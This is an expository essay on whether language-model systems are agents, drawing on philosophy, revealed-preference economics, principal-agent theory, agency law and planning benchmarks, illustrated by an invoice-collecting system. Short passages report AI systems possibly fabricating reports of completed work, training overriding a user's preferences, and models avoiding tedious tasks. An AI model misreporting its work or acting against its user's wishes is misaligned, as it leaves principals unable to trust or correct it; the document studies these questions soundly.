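The clerk didn't invent all her goals either. Her hunger comes from evolution, her dislike of debt may come from her upbringing, and her employer told her to collect the money. If the system's goals don't count because they came from outside, hers don't seem to count either. On this view, a goal can be one's own even if it came from elsewhere.

Barandiaran and colleagues had already accepted that social norms can begin outside an individual, who then internalises them, lives up to them or fails to, and is affected by the result. The clerk's failures can change how her colleagues see her and how she sees herself. So the reply answers the objection that engineers chose the system's goals, but not the objection that failure has no consequences for the system.

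A language model comes closest to having something at stake during training. When its output scores badly, software changes its parameters, so failure affects it. In ordinary use, its parameters stay the same even if a payment reminder it writes brings in no money.

A designer could give the system something to lose. For example, the wholesaler could let it pay for its own computing from a share of the debts it collects, and switch it off when the money runs out. Failure would then threaten the system's existence, as it threatens the bacterium's. Defenders of the three conditions could answer that the money only buys maintenance that people carry out, whereas the bacterium rebuilds itself. Still, it would be odd if merely changing how the wholesaler pays for its billing software brought the software closer to being an agent.

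### The same system on Tuesday

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, start from a more modest requirement. They argue that before asking whether something plans or reasons, we must be able to say what it is and recognise it again. They set four preconditions for agency. An agent must be identifiable, meaning that an observer can tell it apart from its environment and from other agents. It must have continuity within a run and persistence between runs. It must also be consistent, meaning that neither its description nor its conduct is full of contradictions.

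They argue that language models undermine all four. A model keeps no record of one call when it handles the next. Because of random sampling, the same question can get different answers. Small changes in wording can produce large changes in output. The model also deals with the world only through text, which may be ambiguous or incomplete.

Stored notes and tools help, but Perrier and Bennett don't think they solve the problem. A memory file is only more text for the model to read. If two systems run on the same model and share part of their memory, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. A log of tool calls gives investigators a partial record, but the instruction that led to one call today may lead to a different one tomorrow.

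Suppose the wholesaler copies the invoice system's notes to a second office on Monday night, and the provider replaces the underlying model a few hours later. On Tuesday, two systems have Monday's history, and neither runs on Monday's model. If Monday's system gave a customer until Friday to pay, it isn't obvious which of the two, if either, made that promise. This problem doesn't arise for the clerk, who comes back on Tuesday in the same body.

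Only part of the argument is about identity, though. A colleague who gives one answer before lunch and another afterwards is unreliable, but she is still the same colleague. Random sampling and sensitivity to wording seem to be problems of reliability too. Copying and replacement are more serious, because they make it unclear which system is which. Perrier and Bennett base their argument on how models work and on other people's research. They don't measure how far any particular system keeps its identity, but they want developers to start doing so before, during and after deployment.

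### Firms have no bodies

Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies change too. They answer that a person persists no matter how others describe her, and that a company persists because the law reliably treats it as the same company.

The company is an awkward example for them. They cite Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), which argues that groups such as firms can be agents. A firm has no body of its own and may outlive everyone who works for it, and legal records help to settle which firm it is. A registry could similarly help to identify the invoice system by giving it a number, recording which model and notes belong to it, and setting out what happens to its identity when someone copies it. On this view, an agent's identity doesn't have to come from within. That counts against both the individuality condition and Perrier and Bennett's doubts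 about where one system ends and another begins. However, registration wouldn't make the system's answers consistent.

The comparison also doesn't show that the system is an agent. A firm consists largely of people, who want things and can lose their money or their jobs if it fails. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that groups can meet the three conditions without being alive themselves, because they have living members. She makes the same case for people working with tools. A person solving a problem with a computer program forms a larger system with it that can count as an agent, although its intentions come from the human part. Where the system ends may also depend on the observer. Following a suggestion by Fred Cummins, Tomczyk notes that if we treat the kitten and its mother as one system, the source of the warming lies inside it.

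On this account, the clerk and her invoice software could together be an agent. The account doesn't support calling the software an agent when it runs by itself, because without the clerk there is no living member with something at stake. Tomczyk doesn't rule out a wholly artificial agent, but she thinks it would have to maintain itself much as an organism does.

### Leaving it up to the system

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier (2023) holds that something is an agent if matters can be "up to" it. This criterion requires neither metabolism nor anything to lose. She takes the idea from the philosopher Helen Steward, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil later started from it too. She prefers it to a definition by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, on which an agent is roughly anything that initiates a change in its environment. Floridi and Sanders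 accept that by their definition there is no difference between a human being and an earthquake. Van Lier objects that "agent" then adds nothing to "cause".

Steward holds that agents settle things. An animal has to eat, but it settles when to go, which way and how fast. Its nature and surroundings limit its options, and van Lier adds that its personal history does too. Agents therefore behave in recognisable patterns but are not wholly predictable. We often know roughly how a friend will take bad news, but not exactly what she will do. Van Lier calls this "indeterminate determinability", a term borrowed from Edmund Husserl.

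The criterion is harder to apply to machines. Van Lier discusses "self-driving laboratories", in which an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and runs them on a robotic platform. Such a system looks autonomous compared with ordinary laboratory equipment, but it may only be automation at a higher level compared with a chemist, since its designers have fixed the range of possible experiments and often the method of choosing between them.

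She sees arguments both for and against counting language models as agents, since the probabilities make their output determinable but random sampling makes it indeterminate. It seems to her that an agent must also be able to do nothing, and she asks whether a model can decline to respond or settle anything without a prompt. She regards a chatbot's text as a joint product of the model and the user who prompts and corrects it.

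The invoice system is a partial answer. A timer can start it with no user present, and it can leave the email tool unused. It has to produce some output whenever it runs, but that hardly matters to the customer if the system decides not to send a letter.

### Sampling and choosing

If random sampling were what made something "up to" a system, a pair of dice would qualify too. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that sampling doesn't amount to choice. His conclusion concerns moral responsibility, and he reaches it in five steps:

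1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on language models lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to own their actions.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

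"Intentionality" here means being about something. Someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought that is about the dog for her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Owning an action means being able to stand by it or disown it. A person who deceives someone can answer for it, but a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure usually can't.

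The claim about language models in step 4 needs the most support, and it is where sampling comes in. The probabilities of the possible next tokens come from scores, written z, that the network computes:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

The number τ is called the temperature. When it is close to zero, the token with the highest score is almost certain to come next, and raising it makes the others more likely. Keshet argues that a model drawing a token at random does not endorse the result. He thinks the same of reasoning models, because one that writes several solutions and takes the most frequent is still selecting by statistics, without treating the alternatives as competing reasons.

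He is right that randomness isn't choice, but this only removes a bad argument for agency. Programmers can set the temperature so low that chance plays almost no part, and the invoice system will still write to some customers and not to others. That difference comes from the scores the network computes before any random draw. Whether that computation could ever amount to choosing is a separate question.

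Keshet bases this on older arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that a machine which only handles symbols has no access to what they mean. He adds that training teaches a model statistical regularities in text, and that models don't sample during training. That is true of pre-training, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well, as Barandiaran and Almendros describe. Keshet's account of how a model learns to produce answers is therefore incomplete, though this doesn't show that the answers mean anything to the model.

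Functionalists think a state is a belief or an intention because of the causal role it plays, so a machine with the right organisation would have beliefs and intentions. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists can require the right internal organisation as well as the right outputs, and may deny that being meaningful to the system is anything further. Step 4 relies on the assumption that intrinsic intentionality is more than causal organisation. Functionalists reject that assumption, and Keshet's reply mostly restates it rather than defending it.

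Keshet's disagreement with compatibilists is narrower. They hold that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, provided that the process that produced it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this, but denies that language models respond to reasons in the required sense. A compatibilist could dispute step 4 on the evidence. Suppose the invoice system holds back a reminder when it reads that the goods arrived damaged, but sends it when it reads that the customer has moved to a new office. It then responds to something that is in fact a reason. Keshet would still require the system to recognise the damage *as* a reason and endorse its decision, which the experiment can't show. He also points out that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then defend breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two.

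### Agents that nobody blames

Even if all five of Keshet's steps are sound, they show only that language models aren't morally responsible. Concluding that they aren't agents at all requires a further premise, that only morally responsible beings are agents. Van Lier disputes only this premise, using the example of a cat that scratches the couch. The cat is an agent, since it is up to the cat whether it scratches, but nobody holds it responsible, because nobody expects it to understand why scratching upsets people. A twelve-year-old who writes on the wall is held responsible because people expect a child of that age to understand. Keshet's own phrase, "commitment-bearing agency", also leaves room for other kinds of agency.

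Freire, Nahon and colleagues, including van Lier, suggest the term "agentic tool" for the middle ground in their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). An agentic tool pursues goals that people specify and acts with some independence, but it is not presumed to have human-like intentions and bears no moral responsibility. The invoice system fits this description. Freire and colleagues reserve "moral agency" for the capacity to act for moral reasons and answer for one's conduct. They use "agentic tool" to describe how such systems operate, and they find no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people often ascribe to them.

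A system can also do useful work without having anything at stake, as the invoice system can when it writes to eleven debtors. Having something at stake isn't enough to make such work possible, since a bacterium has its life at stake and can't do office work. Because the invoice system has nothing to lose, an employer who relies on it can't make it more careful by threatening to dismiss it.

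## What do economists mean by an agent, and do language models fit?

Economists use the word "agent" in two senses. The first is a chooser whose decisions look like the pursuit of consistent preferences. The second is a party hired to act for somebody else, whom economists call the principal. The accounts clerk is an agent in the first sense when she does her own shopping and in the second when she writes to debtors for the wholesaler. Neither definition refers to desires as philosophers understand them. An economist who says that a shopper "prefers" tea is summarizing what she buys.

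### Tea, coffee and a contradiction

Economists work out preferences from purchases by a method called revealed preference. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it goes back to a consistency condition that Paul Samuelson stated in 1938. If a shopper could have afforded basket B and took basket A, she has revealed that she likes A at least as much as B. In symbols, the basket xᵢ that she chose at prices pᵢ is revealed preferred to another basket xⱼ if

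pᵢ · xⱼ ≤ pᵢ · xᵢ

The left side is what xⱼ would have cost that day, and the right side is what she spent. If xⱼ was strictly cheaper, her preference is strict, because she could have bought it and had money left for something more. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference, if a chain of such comparisons leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, no purchase may show a strict preference for xⱼ over xᵢ. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function, a rule that scores baskets by how good they are, could have produced them all.

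Suppose an office lets a language-model system spend £10 a week on tea and coffee, and prices change between the first week and the second.

| | Price of tea, coffee | Packets bought | Cost | What the other week's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1, £2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | £10 | £8 |
| Week 2 | £2, £1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | £10 | £8 |

In week 1 the system chose the first basket when it could have bought the second and had £2 left, so it strictly prefers the first. In week 2 it chose the second when it could have bought the first and had £2 left, so it strictly prefers the second. No utility function can assign each basket a higher value than the other.

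Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how bad such a contradiction is. It counts a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. If e is 0.9, the office's £10 counts as £9. The rejected basket cost £8, which is still £1 under budget, so the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, the budget counts as £8, exactly the price of the rejected basket. The two weeks' choices then imply only that the system likes each basket at least as much as the other, so it could be indifferent between them. The index is therefore 0.8, which means roughly that the buyer may be wasting up to a fifth of the money.

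A perfect score of 1 is easier to get than it sounds. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 even when the purchases break the axiom, if a rejected basket would have cost exactly the whole budget. A one-line program that always spends half the money on tea and half on coffee also scores 1, because its purchases are always consistent. The index therefore measures only consistency. Researchers have run tests of this kind on rats and pigeons.

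### GPT-3.5 with a hundred points

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to apply the procedure to a language model. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, 100 points to divide between two goods at random prices. They calculated each score from 25 such decisions and collected 100 scores for each of four pairs of goods. They also recruited 347 Americans, some of whom made the same decisions while others saw the altered versions described below. The table gives average efficiency scores.

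| Choice between | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The model scored higher than the people in the standard version of the test. The test is hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated buyers choosing at random broke the axiom. When the price of a good rose, the model also cut its purchases of that good more regularly than the people did.

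Then the researchers changed "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". The budgets stayed the same, but the model's scores fell in all four cases. They fell again when it had to pick from eleven combinations instead of naming its own amounts. People's scores also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues suspect that in an unfamiliar format the model relied on phrases common in its training text, such as "equal split". GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but later models also show near-perfect consistency in one format and much less in another.

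### Ranking states of the world

Two years later, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, moved from baskets of goods to states of the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models over and over which of two they would prefer. They showed each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each description from the answers:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

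Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes have the same average, the formula predicts that the model picks each one half the time. If the averages differ by as much as the combined spread, it predicts that the model picks the better one about 84% of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in about a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in under 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

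In the most notorious result, the curves fitted to GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues had not asked the model about that trade, and they note that it may deny any such preference if asked directly.

But their questions allowed only "A" or "B". *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a scale that had a neutral midpoint with one that didn't, using the same countries, and the model ranked the countries unevenly when it could not answer that the lives were equal. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. "Equal" is compatible with the economist's definition, since a utility function can give two things the same score. "Depends" is more of a problem because it leaves the pair unranked, which a forced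 choice hides.

### The same options in a different order

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran the most complete test against the economist's axioms. They start from a mathematical coincidence. The formula that turns a network's scores into token probabilities, which Keshet discussed when he argued that sampling isn't choosing, is the same as a formula for human choice that Daniel McFadden published in 1972. McFadden's version has a utility for each option plus random noise:

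Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

In a language model, uᵢ is the network's score for token i, τ is the temperature, and ε is noise drawn from a lopsided bell-shaped distribution. Economists normally estimate utilities from people's choices, but they can read an open model's scores directly. Fitting the formula doesn't alone make a model an economic agent, because the formula also describes how a model picks the next word of a poem. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the axioms as conditions that a model may fail.

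They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by writing a single letter. All twelve always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely ranked portfolios in a cycle. All were also averse to risk, to very different degrees. The researchers summarized each model's attitude as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. Take a safe portfolio returning 6% with a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one returning 12% with a standard deviation of 30. With β at 0.0031, the value for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the risky portfolio wins by about 8.8 to 5.6. With Ministral's 0.0114, the safe one wins by about 4.4 to 0.1. A firm that asked both models the same vague question would get opposite advice.

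The models did worst when nothing economically important had changed. When A and B were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means favouring neither label. That costs nobody money, as Buchanan and Foster point out, but when two portfolios are nearly as good as each other, their order on the page can decide which one a model picks. Adding a plainly inferior third portfolio also shifted the odds between the original two. A model's ranking of the portfolios was fairly stable, but the strength of its preferences varied. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers tested no people.

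Language models' everyday choices depend on how the question is presented, but studies differ on which part of the presentation matters. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), rewording a request mostly had little effect on the answers, while reordering the options changed them substantially for all six models. No ordering made the models' answers match the human ones. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models weighed money against inconvenience, and switching the prompt from English to French, Dutch or Chinese often greatly raised the price they put on inconvenience.

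*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that human moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and treats it as unsettled whether the effect is larger in models. Chen and colleagues found a larger effect in the model, but they tested only one old model and two changes of format. Since people share this weakness, it would be unfair to use it to deny that language models make choices. Still, a preference measured in one format may not hold in another.

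### Choosing work and then doing it

A model's answer to a hypothetical choice commits it to nothing, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made twenty models start on whichever task they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version twice as long, such as converting ten temperatures or twenty. They picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output. The difference was larger in more capable models. A company would have little reason to train an office product to avoid tedious work, since much of the work people want to hand over is tedious.

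Another experiment used GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations. The models tended to choose professional and technical assignments over those from real estate. The evidence that better models choose more coherently is weak in this experiment, because it largely disappeared when the researchers removed the models that strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position. The experiment also had no human comparison, so a clerk may avoid dull work just as much.

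Models' choices seem more informative about their preferences than their statements are. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' decisions described their later actions much better than stated preferences did. However, offices rarely let software pick its assignments. More often, the system has to choose on someone's behalf, and then that person's preferences are the relevant ones.

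Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined that situation by having language models estimate what a person would pay for various things. If a model estimates that the office manager would pay £120 for one chair and £90 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay £30 to swap the second for the first. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them accurately. A buyer relying on such estimates could make a bad swap even if each estimate looked sensible.

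### Hiring someone to act for you

Principal-agent theory studies what happens when one person acts for another. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling described an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages someone to perform a service and delegates some decisions to that person. If both parties look after their own interests, the agent won't always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring, and the agent on assurances of good behaviour, but some loss usually remains because removing it would cost more than it is worth. Jensen and Meckling counted the monitoring, the assurances and the remaining loss as agency costs.

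The trouble arises because the principal can't see everything the agent does or knows. With hidden action, the wholesaler can see that a customer hasn't paid but not whether the clerk tried hard to reach him. With hidden information, the clerk knows something relevant that her employer doesn't, such as how careful she was in her previous job or how likely this customer is to pay.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) is the classic analysis of pay under hidden action. Suppose a customer pays up 80% of the time if the clerk telephones and 50% of the time if she only sends a form letter, and that telephoning is a nuisance she would put at £15. On a fixed salary she has no financial reason to call. With a bonus of B for each debt collected, she gains by calling if

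0.8B − 15 ≥ 0.5B

so the bonus must be at least £50. The bonus also makes her income uncertain, since one time in five she telephones and gets nothing. If she dislikes risk, the firm must pay her more overall to accept the arrangement. Holmström showed that the firm should therefore use any further evidence that helps to reveal her effort. If the telephone log shows every call, the firm can reward the calls themselves and leave the bad luck out of her pay.

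### No wage, no notice, no lawsuit

None of the quantities in that inequality applies to the invoice system. Extra work is no burden to the system, though it may raise the wholesaler's computing bill, and the system can't spend a bonus. The wholesaler doesn't have to match what the system could earn elsewhere, because the system can't leave. If the system ruins a customer relationship, nobody can recover damages from it, because it owns nothing.

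Hidden action is still a problem with language models. An employer who reads "eleven reminders sent" has to check whether they were, because the system may have made the result up. The log of tool calls is more complete than any record of a clerk's day, but somebody has to read it, and it doesn't show why the network produced a given call. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers the objection that better technology will let principals observe everything. It replies that a model may hold relevant information in internal states that people can't interpret, and that seeing those states wouldn't reliably reveal how the system would use them.

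The problem of hidden information also applies to language models. According to *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025), an organization can't tell how well a ready-made model will fit its purposes without further information. It can screen the model before adopting it, as it would a job applicant. Screening a model is in one respect easier than interviewing an applicant, because the wholesaler can run the model on a thousand old invoices overnight. It has to repeat the test when the provider changes the model.

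The clerk's conflict of interest comes from wanting an easier day or more money, while a system's comes from training, which may have left it with a dislike of tedious tasks or an attitude to risk that its user never asked for. The provider's wishes also influence what the system does. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which a model's earlier training could override its user's preference. Such a system in effect has a second principal, which can be a good thing, for instance when the user wants help with a fraud.

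The theory fits worst on incentive pay. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* also describes work by Kirshner and colleagues, who had models play both employer and worker in a game about effort. The models favoured enforceable incentive contracts over trust, and moved closer to the theoretical prediction when they deliberated more. But a player in that game only announces its effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a reward changes real work. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models. The choices were consistent enough that the utilities predicted about 94% of those held back for checking. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and incident reports, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won a competition. The model ranked that outcome high in some cases and low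 in others.

Language models judged the pieces without knowing which was which, and chose the one written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt also told the model to work hard, the resulting piece was judged better 76.8% of the time. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" helped. So the models could do better work when told to, but the prize made no difference. The models may have treated the imaginary sponsor as imaginary, and funding a policy is not the same as paying a wage. Still, the result casts doubt on managing these systems by rewards, as economists assume one can manage a clerk, and it weakens the case for treating the models' rankings as motives.

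With a language model, an employer can instead change the preferences themselves. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards a target level of risk aversion (β = 0.0045) and measured 0.00456 on portfolios it had not seen in training. Bonus schemes do not set a person's preferences in this way. The method requires the principal to specify exactly what she wants, which is easier for portfolios than for how sharply to write to an old customer.

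The companies and people around the system still respond to economic incentives. The software provider wants to keep the account, can withdraw the service, and has assets that a court could seize. The wholesaler's contract with the provider replaces part of its old relationship with the clerk.

### Who can be an agent in law

Lawyers use "agent" for much the same relationship but add conditions about who can enter it. The usual reference in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law. Under its definition, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on his behalf and "subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty.

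At common law, both the principal and the agent must be persons. A company qualifies because it is a legal person. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the invoice system can't be an agent, no matter how well it chooses or how much discretion it has. Its reply "Certainly, I'll take care of that" is not legal consent.

The difference matters when an offer is unauthorized. If the clerk offers a customer six months to pay although her manager has forbidden it, the firm may still be bound. Under the rule on apparent authority in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, this happens if the customer reasonably believed that she had authority and that belief can be traced to something the firm did, such as giving her the title of credit controller. If the system makes the offer, there is no agent whose authority a court could examine.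 On the instrument view, the offer is the firm's own message, like a letter from its printer, even though nobody at the firm decided to make it. Some legal scholars would prefer to give such programs the legal status of agents, mainly to protect the people who use them and deal with them. That would require a change in the law, but the program wouldn't need to have a mind, just as company law doesn't require a company to have one.

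### Capital that does a clerk's tasks

Economists who study automation usually don't treat the invoice system as an agent. In their widely used work, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a collection of tasks that either labour or capital can perform, and automation as capital taking over tasks that people used to do. On this view the system is capital, like a franking machine. The wholesaler rents it, and its owner receives the income. If demand for debt collection doubles, a clerk can ask for a rise, whereas the system's provider rents out another copy.

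A thing can be capital and still be an agent in one of the other senses. A guard dog is property and has no contract, but it chooses between meat and biscuits consistently enough to count as an agent in the sense of making consistent choices. A clerk who chooses inconsistently between tea and coffee is still her employer's agent. The invoice system is capital, and its choices are fairly consistent while the format stays the same. It creates some of the problems of a hired agent, but pay, the usual remedy, does not work on it. Before renting it, the wholesaler needs to know which of the clerk's tasks it can finish and how much of the work somebody will have to check or redo.

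## How long a piece of work can they plan and carry through?

Suppose auditors are coming to the wholesaler in six weeks, and the manager wants two years of unpaid accounts cleared up before then. The clerk needs a plan, such as starting with the oldest debts and leaving disputed ones to the sales manager. She has to carry it out across several hundred accounts while keeping track of which ones she has dealt with. If she finds in the second week that someone has been crediting payments to the wrong customers, she has to revise the plan, since many of the debts may not exist.

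Making a plan, following it and noticing when it stops making sense are separate skills, and a language-model system may be good at one and bad at another. Early research mostly tested whether a model could write a correct plan. Later experiments gave the model a plan and tested whether it could follow it. The best-known measure today is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It measures planning, execution and revision together, so a better score doesn't show which of them improved.

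### Stacking blocks

*PlanBench* (2022) tests language models on puzzles from automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence. In its Blocksworld puzzles, a robot hand moves one block at a time, and the model has to plan the moves that turn one arrangement of stacks into another. A program checks each move, so the scoring doesn't depend on human judgment. Other tests cover predicting what a plan will lead to and replanning after an unexpected change. GPT-4 did best when the researchers only restated the goal, and it fell short on most of the tests.

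Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, concluded that language models can't plan on their own. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. Results got worse when they gave the blocks and moves in a puzzle unrelated names, although this doesn't change the puzzle's logic or affect an ordinary planning program. They suspected that the models were retrieving plans imperfectly from memory. They proposed having the model suggest plans and separate programs check them.

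OpenAI's o1, which came out later that year, was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Kambhampati's group tested a preview version in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld puzzles, but only 52.8% of those with disguised names and about 24% of larger ones that needed 20 to 40 moves.

Task length was also central to a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that Apple researchers published in June 2025. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. Reasoning models did well with few disks but failed completely as the number grew, even when the prompt contained a method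 for solving the puzzle. The researchers took this as a sign of limits on the models' reasoning. Critics replied that the models had to write out every move and that the longest solutions exceeded the permitted output length. Some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution.

The result with the method in the prompt is weak evidence about planning, because following a known method is execution. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake only about 36% of the time. But the critics didn't explain why a model that made about a hundred correct moves with the disks went wrong after a handful in a small river-crossing puzzle that did have a solution. That difference fits Kambhampati's suspicion about retrieval, since the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks.

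Newer models have done better. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave GPT-5 puzzles of the kind used in an international planning competition. It solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. Disguising the names in the puzzles still lowered its score, but less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models. The claim that language models can't plan unaided is therefore out of date for puzzles with fixed rules. The result doesn't settle whether they can plan a task like the clerk's audit, which has no list of permitted moves.

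### One error in a hundred

If a system gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent and any error ruins the work, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps at which this falls to one half is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which is about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. On a test of single steps, the second system would look less than one percentage point better, but it can do work ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where they argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

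The formula is too pessimistic about a system that can repair its mistakes. If it catches and corrects a share r of its errors, the reliability of each step rises to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

A system that gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine in ten of its errors will, on average, complete as many steps before an uncorrected error as one that gets 99.9% right and corrects none. The invoice system corrects an error when an email bounces and it finds another address. But corrections take extra steps, and some errors can't be undone, such as sending a sharp letter to a customer who paid last week.

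The formula can also be too optimistic, because one error may make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave each model a list that paired words with numbers. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to add the matching numbers to a running total. Accuracy on each step fell as the run went on. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn.

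One possible cause was the growing amount of text in the context window. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the record of the run. The model made new errors more often when the record contained more of them, and using a larger model did not fix this. The fault is understandable in a network that learned to continue documents, since a page with many arithmetic errors is likely to continue with more. A clerk who finds three mistakes in her own ledger would normally start checking more carefully.

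Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem. They could also do more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 did over a thousand and Claude Sonnet 4 did 432, while models that answered directly managed only a handful. The task was very easy and repeated many times, so these figures don't translate into hours of office work, but they do show that a model can fail at long work even when it has both the knowledge and the plan.

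### Timing the work

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people to complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR updates the results on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours.

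METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses experts' estimates. It then puts the model in a scaffold, runs it six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has the form

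P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it is usually much shorter than the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve, which passes through 90% at about seven minutes. The shorter figures are more relevant to an employer who wants work that rarely needs redoing, although METR says it can't yet measure very high reliability, such as 99%, with the tasks it has.

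The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Systems typically finish several times faster when they succeed. Each step in a long task depends on what came before, so chasing a thousand debtors with a standard letter counts as one short task done a thousand times.

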